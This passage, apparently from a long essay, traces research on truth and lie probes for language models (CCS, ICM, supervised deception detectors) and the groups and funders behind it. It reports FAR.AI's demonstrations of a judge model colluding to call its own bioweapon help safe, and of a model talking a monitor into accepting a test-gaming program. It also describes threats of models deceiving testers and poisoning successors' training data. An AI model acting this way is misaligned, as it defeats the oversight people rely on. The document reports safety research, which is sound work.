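where $p_s^+$ is the probe's output for the safe statement followed by "Yes", and the other terms follow the same pattern. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.92 after the safe statement and 0.14 after the harmful one, and "No" the remainder, the index is 0.20. If it gives "Yes" 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77, because the probe accepts both statements.

In the larger of the 16 models, replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed the index by 0.32 on average, while building the pairs differently changed it by only 0.07. The probes were therefore sensitive to negation, which earlier probes had failed to handle. But Sadiekh and colleagues excluded models whose probes never reached 62.5 percent accuracy, and probes reached 75 percent in only 28 percent of the larger models' layers. A low index is also weak evidence by itself, since a probe that outputs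 0 for all four texts gets a perfect score. Even an accurate probe might be detecting which statements are socially acceptable rather than which ones the model represents as true.

### From a weak supervisor to no supervisor

In December 2023, Burns and new co-authors published a study of weak-to-strong generalization. They asked whether a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels could become more accurate than the supervisor. A small language model stood in for the human supervisor, and a larger one stood in for a future system that knows more than people do.

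"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and GPT-4 ended up performing well above its supervisor. It came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was also rewarded for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. Like CCS, the method assumes that a pretrained model already has the knowledge and that training only has to bring it out, but it uses faulty labels to specify the task. The strong model may therefore learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes, as the "human simulator" in the ELK report does.

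Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the supervisor. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the pretrained model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, show the model the ones already labelled, and choose the label to which it assigns the highest probability.
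3. If two labels now contradict each other, try the combinations that don't and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the new set of labels if its overall score is higher. If the score is lower, keep the set only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

The search can return to an example and change its label, so early mistakes need not be permanent. When it ends, the researcher fine-tunes the model on the labels or puts them in its prompt as worked examples. The score is

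$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $I$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ is usually 50. Take the statements "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Japan", "5 + 3 = 8" and "5 + 3 = 9", with invented probabilities:

| Labels, in order | Probability of each label given the other three | Sum of logarithms | Contradictory pairs |
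|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 |
| All true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 |

The correct labels are more predictable than the other consistent sets, but labeling everything true is more predictable still. The sum, multiplied by 50, is about −10 for the all-true labels and −21 for the correct ones, and subtracting a few points for contradictions doesn't reverse the order. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so step 3 repairs them directly. When they removed the consistency rules, the search almost always gave every example the same label on one task but rarely did so on another.

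### How well did it work?

Wen and colleagues used Llama 3 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters to compare ICM with training on labels. The four tasks were checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), recognising true answers to TruthfulQA questions, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on labels |
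|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Blog posts | – | 79.7 | 80.5 |

These figures are percentages of correct answers. The labels were correct answers except on Alpaca, where each was one person's judgement. CCS trains a small probe, while ICM produces labels that are used to retrain the model itself, so the large gap between their scores doesn't show that ICM has the better objective.

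The blog posts come closest to what Burns originally hoped for, because the model was better than people at identifying a blogger's gender. Five annotators were right about 60 percent of the time. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the researchers could check answers that the annotators could not have supplied reliably.

Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant without human preference labels. In the first version of the paper, published by Anthropic in June 2025, an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60 percent of comparisons against one trained with human supervision. In a revised version, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, the two assistants were about equal on average, with the unsupervised one better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding. People still had to describe the goal, which was to judge which reply was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". A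 model that Anthropic used in production scored the assistants.

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, examined which parts of ICM produced these results. Much simpler methods came close to matching ICM, as they had with CCS in 2023. On Alpaca, showing the model one example with a random label came within a percentage point of showing it correctly labelled examples. Fine-tuning on the model's own initial answers, after removing contradictions, nearly matched fine-tuning on correct labels for both Alpaca and GSM8K. A probe they built on ICM's idea of predictable labels performed about as well as CCS.

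The high score on TruthfulQA may come partly from a leak of the correct labels. The consistency rule allowed two answers to share a label only if their correct labels matched. For a question about the largest European city that doesn't host a national government, several of the listed answers were false, and the rule restricted the search to labelling them all true or all false. If the model recognised one as clearly wrong, it could label the others correctly without assessing each one.

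Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to 46 percent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A researcher without labels would not know when to stop. On the blog posts, accuracy reached about 65 percent and then fell to 60. They measured the untrained model's accuracy on this task at about 75 percent, roughly 10 points higher than Wen and colleagues had, which leaves less hidden ability for ICM to bring out.

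The comparison with labels also holds only for fairly small training sets. With more than ten times as many correct labels, fine-tuning improved by about 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly either didn't improve or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size, partly because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples, so labelling ten times as many takes about a hundred times as much.

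### Why would agreement among answers improve accuracy?

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods can work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability a model assigns to the whole set, with each answer conditioned on the ones before it. ICM's score is closely related, but conditions each label on all the others. Coherent answers are compressible because a model that can predict most of them needs fewer bits to record them. Maximising coherence therefore works like regularisation, a standard method that penalises complicated solutions to stop a model from fitting noise in its data.

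Their main theorem is that, when only some examples are labelled, the penalty of this kind with the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy is the one that uses the model whose predictions best match the process that produced the correct answers. A pretrained language model is usually the closest match available. In this account, the text on which the model was trained provided supervision all along. The authors stress that the method with the best guarantee isn't necessarily the best in practice, and they did not compare this penalty with others.

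One of their examples also shows that seeking coherence can mean accepting more mistakes overall, because it maximises the chance that the entire set of answers is right. Suppose 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Another 35 percent put mustard on their burgers, and 35 percent put ketchup on their fries, but only 17.5 percent do both. Mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair of answers, at 30 percent. But someone who guessed mustard and ketchup would get 0.7 answers right on average, compared with 0.6 for mayonnaise twice.

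Qiu and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. Repeatedly revising a small Llama model's answers to 100 mathematics problems, using its other answers as context, raised accuracy from 24.9 to 35.6 percent. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9 percent, so many runs had got worse again by the end. In another test, a very small model assigned higher probability to deceptive solutions by GPT-5 than to honest ones, but a score based on how well several solutions fitted together ranked the honest ones higher. The score is a promising way to detect deception without labels, but the test used one kind of mathematics problem and an explicit instruction to deceive.

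### The 2026 stress test

Most of these successes came from convenient datasets. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of methods on less convenient ones. Some methods used no labels, including CCS, the principal component and "bootstrapping", in which a model's answers become the examples in its next prompt. Others trained a probe on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would work on harder tasks. The researchers also tried combining the two approaches and pooling up to 256 probes.

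Their first set of tests contained features more salient than truth. When the prompt included a professor's preference, assigned at random, for one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when punctuation was added and less than 2 when the tense was changed, as one would expect if the loss depends on how salient the feature is.

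The researchers planted nothing in a collection of politicians' statements and similar claims, but when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. Only pooled principal components avoided this, and they failed a similar test on online comments, where the prompt asked about sexual content and most methods detected toxicity at least as well. The probes trained on number comparisons failed both tests despite having labels from that easy task.

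Another set of tests used unbalanced data, which can cause normalisation to remove the signal for truth. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 with the 8B version. In the mathematics tests, CCS got worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected, but its performance stayed the same or improved when all of them were wrong, which nobody has explained.

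Finally, they mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores on the mathematics and uncertain ones on the politics, so they measured how much of the spread in all the scores came from the mathematics. This share would be 100 percent if correct solutions scored 1, incorrect ones −1 and every opinion 0, and 50 percent if the opinions also scored 1 or −1. Every method without labels for this task stayed below 60 percent. CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics, while bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

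No method did reliably well on all three challenges, even though the researchers used the test labels to decide which side of an unsupervised probe meant "true". They did not test ICM or any method that retrains the model. In place of ICM they used bootstrapping, which takes less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels on ordinary data, but ICM might still do better than these results suggest. Some of the datasets are also artificial, particularly the mixture of mathematics and politics.

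### Which objections to CCS still apply?

Farquhar and colleagues' proof that any set of answers can have a perfect CCS loss doesn't apply to ICM, whose score depends on whether the answers to different questions can be predicted from one another. In the example with Paris, the arbitrary labels in the third row are consistent but hard to predict in this way. ICM also largely avoids the problem of deciding which group of answers is true, because the model has learned what "true" and "false" usually mean, so reversed labels are less predictable.

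The objection about salience still applies. A model can infer the rule "agrees with the professor" from a few examples, so labels that follow it can be as predictable as correct ones. Wen and colleagues showed the reverse case, where the researcher wants something that isn't salient. They asked for the better of two poems but counted a poem as better only if it mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

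Simulated beliefs remain a problem for the same reason. A model that has read many people who share a set of misconceptions can predict one misconception from another. Bootstrapping improved accuracy on TruthfulQA even without the leaky consistency rule, which is some evidence that this problem can be avoided. But the misconceptions in TruthfulQA are well known, and many writers have corrected them in print. None of these studies tested a shared misconception that nobody has corrected.

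Choosing a prompt, a layer or a stopping point without labels also remains difficult, and Canavan and colleagues warn that failures could go unnoticed. If a company used such a method to look for AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss, it would have no correct answers to check the results against. Good scores on ordinary mathematics problems would reassure the company even if the method had learned to detect document length instead of crime.

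## Who changed direction, and how fast?

The shift from CCS to labelled data began before Google DeepMind's critique of December 2023 and was not universal. EleutherAI had turned to supervised probes about three months earlier, while Burns kept working on methods that need few or no human labels. Several of the later deception detectors came from newcomers such as Apollo Research. Some researchers explained their choices at the time, but other moves can be traced only through the names on successive papers.

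### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's safety team took up CCS because it wanted a deception detector, and dropped the method when it kept finding other features. This work was a small part of the team's research. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, name three "big bets" of the previous year and a half: helping people judge AI outputs that they couldn't judge alone, testing models for dangerous abilities, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network. They list the CCS critique under "Emerging Topics", a heading for one-off questions and areas that might deserve a longer commitment.

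Shah and Farquhar, who had both co-written the critique, were modest about it. The team had wanted to show that a model contains many truth-like features, especially features for the beliefs of other agents. They wrote that they "didn't quite hit that goal", probably because their language model was too weak. The summary mentions no new experiment to rule out the other explanations they had considered in 2023. They described the opposing hope, that truth-like features are few, as one that people "at least had in late 2022", so they apparently thought the enthusiasm had faded.

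None of the projects that Shah and colleagues highlight is a deception detector, but the team still studied activations without labels. Its main interpretability project used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few features chosen out of a very large set. Researchers don't specify these features in advance, and work out afterwards what each one represents. CCS was supposed to pick out truth by itself, which is a much more demanding task. Farquhar also led a study, published in *Nature*, that still used consistency, but measured it across a model's text outputs to predict false answers.

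DeepMind returned to deception detectors in November 2025, with a paper by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda on why they are hard to evaluate. None of the three had written DeepMind's earlier critique of CCS, so the new paper is weak evidence that the original team changed its mind. Chughtai had co-written Apollo's paper on deception probes nine months earlier, so someone who had built a supervised detector helped write the main critique of how researchers test them.

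### EleutherAI and Cadenza Labs

EleutherAI and Cadenza Labs began with the same software and then split over the use of labels. Cadenza grew out of the group of four trainees who had proposed extensions to CCS early in 2023. Together with EleutherAI, they rewrote the original CCS code as a library called elk, named after the problem it was meant to help solve, eliciting latent knowledge. In September 2023, Cadenza made its own copy of the library so that it could keep working on unsupervised methods, which it thought were more promising for overseeing AI systems on tasks that people can't check. In a funding request on the website Manifund late that year, Cadenza wrote that the original library's focus had "moved towards methods with supervised probes".

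This is the clearest dated record of a group changing direction, and it comes from a group that disagreed with the change. The dates of EleutherAI's next project are consistent with it. Mallen and colleagues set up the public code for their "quirky" models on 22 September 2023 and posted the paper on 2 December, shortly before the DeepMind critique. EleutherAI's attempt to improve CCS that spring had largely failed, which is a plausible reason for the change, though EleutherAI did not mention it as the reason when it later described the project.

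Cadenza took much longer. It had been asking since April 2023 whether CCS measured what its members thought it did, and it planned to finish a paper on improvements by the end of that year. The paper on Cluster-Norm appeared in July 2024. *Liars' Bench* followed in November 2025, 26 months after Cadenza had copied the library to avoid supervised probes. Laurito and Maiya co-wrote both papers. Hänni, who had led Cadenza's research, worked on Cluster-Norm but not on *Liars' Bench*. In the meantime, he had published on how networks compute with many features at once, another part of Cadenza's original plan.

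The author lists show that Laurito and Maiya moved from repairing an unsupervised search to collecting labelled lies, but not why. They may not have seen this as a change of direction, since a benchmark needs labels to score any detector, including one trained without them. One month before *Liars' Bench* came out, Laurito and colleagues published the paper on their CCS software, in which they still argue that avoiding human labels is sometimes crucial. But they had submitted it 22 months earlier, so it is weak evidence of what they thought in 2025.

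By July 2026 the two groups were working on the same problem again, with Cadenza helping to organise *Aletheia's Quest* and EleutherAI competing in it. EleutherAI says the new interest in lie detection arose because open models had recently become capable enough for it to make sense to ask whether they were being deceptive, and because outside researchers could study them at a reasonable cost.

### Roger, Burns and the people between the two camps

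Fabien Roger changed employers but stayed close to the same subject. After publishing a critical re-analysis of CCS in March 2023, he helped build the software for CCS. The paper by Laurito and colleagues lists him at Redwood Research. By March 2026 he was at Anthropic and had co-written the stress test by Canavan and colleagues, which examined much the same question for a wider range of methods.

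Burns moved away from probes but not towards supervised lie detection. He still aimed to go beyond human labels, but with largely different methods. In the same month as the DeepMind critique, he and colleagues at OpenAI published their study of training strong models on a weaker model's labels. According to EleutherAI, that study also found that requiring the same answer to differently worded questions didn't help to elicit a model's knowledge. This is some evidence that Burns had tried another consistency rule and found that it didn't help. In 2025 he was listed under Anthropic as a co-author of Wen and colleagues' paper on having a model generate its own labels.

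Two of Burns's co-authors on that paper also worked on lie detection. Sam Marks had developed supervised truth probes in 2023 and co-wrote *Liars' Bench* five months after the paper with Burns. Peter Hase, then at Schmidt Sciences, later represented it as an organiser of *Aletheia's Quest*. These researchers did not form separate camps for and against labels.

### Who paid for the early work?

Some funding for the problem came before CCS. In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports many independent AI safety researchers, approved $72,000 for an event for winners of the Alignment Research Center's contest on eliciting latent knowledge. The fund's report on sixteen months of grants, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also records a March 2023 grant of $167,480 to Hänni, Kozaronek, Laurito and Kaklamanos for six months of work on extending CCS.

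Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, was not convinced that CCS would solve much. He thought it might slightly improve monitoring, but that a model trained against such a detector would learn to defeat it. A company that caught its model planning to deceive people would then know about the problem but be unable to fix it. He still thought the warning would be useful, because it might persuade the company to stop. None of the four had an established research record, but Burns and another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, had strongly recommended them.

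Larsen described the project as research on "checking for dishonesty in advanced AI systems". Detecting deception was therefore already a reason to fund CCS three months after the paper appeared, and it was also DeepMind's reason for trying the method. Researchers became interested in lie detectors without first losing faith in unsupervised probes.

No grant on the fund's public list for that period is described as being for supervised truth probes or lie detectors. The nearest entry is $120,000 for unnamed research on truthful and honest AI, awarded in May 2022. The list is incomplete because 52 grantees asked the fund to leave them out of the report. In the following period, the fund paid $40,000 to help Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid write academic papers from their research on steering models through activations. MacDiarmid later co-wrote Anthropic's study of probes for sleeper agents,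 but the grant was not for that study.

Cadenza's grant ended in September 2023. According to the fund's next report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), its standard for making grants was highest around that month because the fund was short of money. It accepted 24 percent of the applications that passed a first screening, compared with 50 percent in the previous period. It also became somewhat stricter about mechanistic interpretability, on the grounds that other funders and employers now supported it.

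Cadenza applied to the fund again at the end of October. It also sought enough on Manifund to pay five people for six months, or at least four people for three months, but raised only a small part of this. According to its closing report on Manifund, the money mainly covered travel and living costs for two people while they worked on the Cluster-Norm paper at FAR.AI's offices in Berkeley. Some went to computing and a conference.

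The general shortage of money is at least as good an explanation as a loss of donor confidence in CCS, because the shortage would have affected Cadenza whatever method it used. The fund's standard also peaked about three months before DeepMind published its critique.

### The money for lie detection in 2026

Funders offered much more in 2026. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability*, its programme page, makes deceptive behaviour the main focus and includes excessive deference to users as an example. The organisation offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for one to three years, plus possible access to its computers. This call for proposals was a pilot, and signs of progress could lead to "a significantly larger investment". UCSC's *Open call* (2026), a notice to science staff at the University of California, Santa Cruz, shows that the call was circulating by 23 March. Applications closed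 on 26 May.

The largest of these grants would be about six times the CCS grant of 2023, but the periods differ. The earlier grant came to about $28,000 a month for four people. A Schmidt project could receive between about $8,000 a month (the minimum spread over three years) and $83,000 a month (the maximum spent in one year). The Schmidt figures are the amounts on offer, which may differ from what Schmidt Sciences eventually awarded. The bigger change is that a funder set up a programme for the subject, when previously one small team had to persuade a fund with many other priorities.

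In its call, Schmidt Sciences counts behaviour as deceptive when a model's words or actions conflict with what its internals represent as true. This is very close to the mismatch Farquhar and colleagues had hoped to measure with CCS, but the preferred tool had changed to supervised probing, which Schmidt Sciences describes as the best current method for detecting such behaviour. That was a generous reading of the evidence, since Anthropic had found four months earlier that asking a model about its own statements worked better than truth probes. The call does not exclude unsupervised methods. It also requires new tools to outperform methods that have no access to a model's internals, which protects the funder if its view of probes is wrong.

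Schmidt Sciences also paid for better tests. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, published on 9 March 2026, invited proposals for new datasets of lies for the competition that became *Aletheia's Quest*. Each selected team would get $10,000 and up to $2,000 for computing, then another $15,000 if it delivered the agreed work. Teams had to explain how they would verify their labels and why their examples would be hard for current detectors.

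Nine teams eventually supplied data. If all received the full amounts, the data cost $243,000, nearly five times the $50,000 the organisers set aside as prizes for the detectors. This split makes sense if Smith and colleagues are right that the shortage of reliable examples is the main obstacle.

On the same day as Cadenza's invitation, FAR.AI also argued for more spending, in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. FAR.AI feared that a model could become deceptive, pass its safety tests by deceiving the testers, and then do harm after release, for example by corrupting the data used to train its successors. Without lie detection, developers might get only one chance. If they could detect lies during testing, they could find a failure, change the training and try again.

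FAR.AI argues for using activations because monitors that read only text have two weaknesses that a linear probe, which has no goals to appeal to and can't be persuaded by an argument, doesn't share. A text monitor as capable as the suspect model might collude with it, and a weaker one might be easy to fool. To demonstrate collusion, FAR.AI trained a model that judged dangerous responses accurately except when it saw its own help with biological weapons, which it always declared safe. To demonstrate the second weakness, it trained another model to write a program that worked only for the one test it had been shown, with a dubious justification. This persuaded a small Llama model acting as the monitor to accept the program, even though the researchers had warned it about this trick.

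These demonstrations show that text monitors can fail in these ways, but not how often they would, because FAR.AI built the models to make the monitors fail. FAR.AI also concedes that probes may cope worse with unfamiliar situations than language models do, because probes start without a language model's broad knowledge. It does this research itself, so it has an interest in the funding it recommends. It also asks AI companies to publish how well their own monitoring works and whether they most need speed, accuracy or few false alarms. This is its least expensive request and may be its most useful, because outside researchers are designing detectors without this information.

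Interest had spread well beyond the groups that first worked on CCS. At a workshop described in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, Nanda of DeepMind spoke about lie detection, and Laurito and Kretschmar presented *Liars' Bench*. Staff from OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute spoke about monitoring. In June 2026 the institute published Cooney and colleagues' large test of lie detectors.

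### How long did the change take?

The table counts the months from the release of the CCS paper.

| Date | Months | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 0 | Burns and colleagues release CCS |
| March 2023 | 3 | Roger publishes his re-analysis, and the Long-Term Future Fund pays for work on CCS |
| April 2023 | 4 | Azaria and Mitchell publish a labelled truth probe |
| September 2023 | 9 | Cadenza copies EleutherAI's library, which has moved towards supervised probes |
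| December 2023 | 12 | DeepMind publishes its critique of CCS |
| April 2024 | 16 | Anthropic tests probes on sleeper agents |
| July 2024 | 19 | Cadenza publishes Cluster-Norm |
| February 2025 | 26 | Apollo publishes its deception probes |
| June 2025 | 30 | Burns and others publish a new method without human labels |
| November 2025 | 35 | Cadenza releases *Liars' Bench*, and DeepMind publishes its paper on evaluating deception detectors |
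| March 2026 | 39 | Schmidt Sciences' call is in circulation |
| July 2026 | 43 | Teams compete in *Aletheia's Quest* |

DeepMind's critique came 12 months after CCS, Apollo's probes 14 months after the critique, and *Liars' Bench* 23 months after the critique. These gaps don't measure how long people took to change their minds. DeepMind's team spent much of the first year trying to make CCS work, and Roger published serious doubts three months after CCS. EleutherAI went from an unsupervised project in spring 2023 to supervised probes by September. Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents appeared only four months after the critique, so Apollo's 14 months look less like a delay in the field's response.

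### Did the critique cause the turn to labels?

DeepMind's "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" says that supervision seemed a good place to start, which is the best direct evidence that the paper moved researchers toward supervised probes. Readers it persuaded to stop using CCS would have found an alternative recommended in the same paper. But its example was Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which was already eight months old, so the recommendation pointed to an existing line of research.

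Much of that research came before the critique. Besides Azaria and Mitchell's probe, Li and colleagues published probes trained on labelled data in June 2023. In October, Zou and colleagues published their honesty direction, and Marks and Tegmark published their truth probes. Apollo later built one of its training sets from Zou's paired instructions and Azaria and Mitchell's facts. It could have assembled the same data even if nobody had criticised CCS.

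The most direct responses to the critique continued the work on unsupervised search. Cluster-Norm was an attempt to rescue the approach. In their paper on the CCS software, Laurito and colleagues also treat the critique as a reason for more work on unsupervised probes.

Negative results in general may have mattered more than this paper. By September 2023, EleutherAI had its own disappointing experiments and the re-analyses by Roger, Emmons, and Levinstein and Herrmann. DeepMind had independently run into similar trouble. On this account, the paper explained a failure that several groups had already encountered, and that failure prompted both the paper and EleutherAI's change of direction.

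Demand for deception detectors also grew for reasons unrelated to CCS. Anthropic's sleeper agents gave researchers a model with a known hidden behaviour to detect. Schmidt Sciences justified its call by saying that language models now commonly mislead users, even on simple tasks, and EleutherAI pointed to more capable open models. Neither the call nor FAR.AI's case for investment mentions CCS. Supervised probes were available and took little compute when these groups wanted a detector, and they would have been attractive even if CCS had worked somewhat better.

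On the available evidence, the critique probably did more to discourage people from starting work on CCS than to encourage them to build supervised detectors. The forum curator knew of dozens of would-be CCS researchers, some of whom presumably chose another subject after reading it. Such decisions leave no paper or grant application. A yearly count of publications or citations might show a drop in new work on CCS after December 2023, but no scholarly source was found that gives one.
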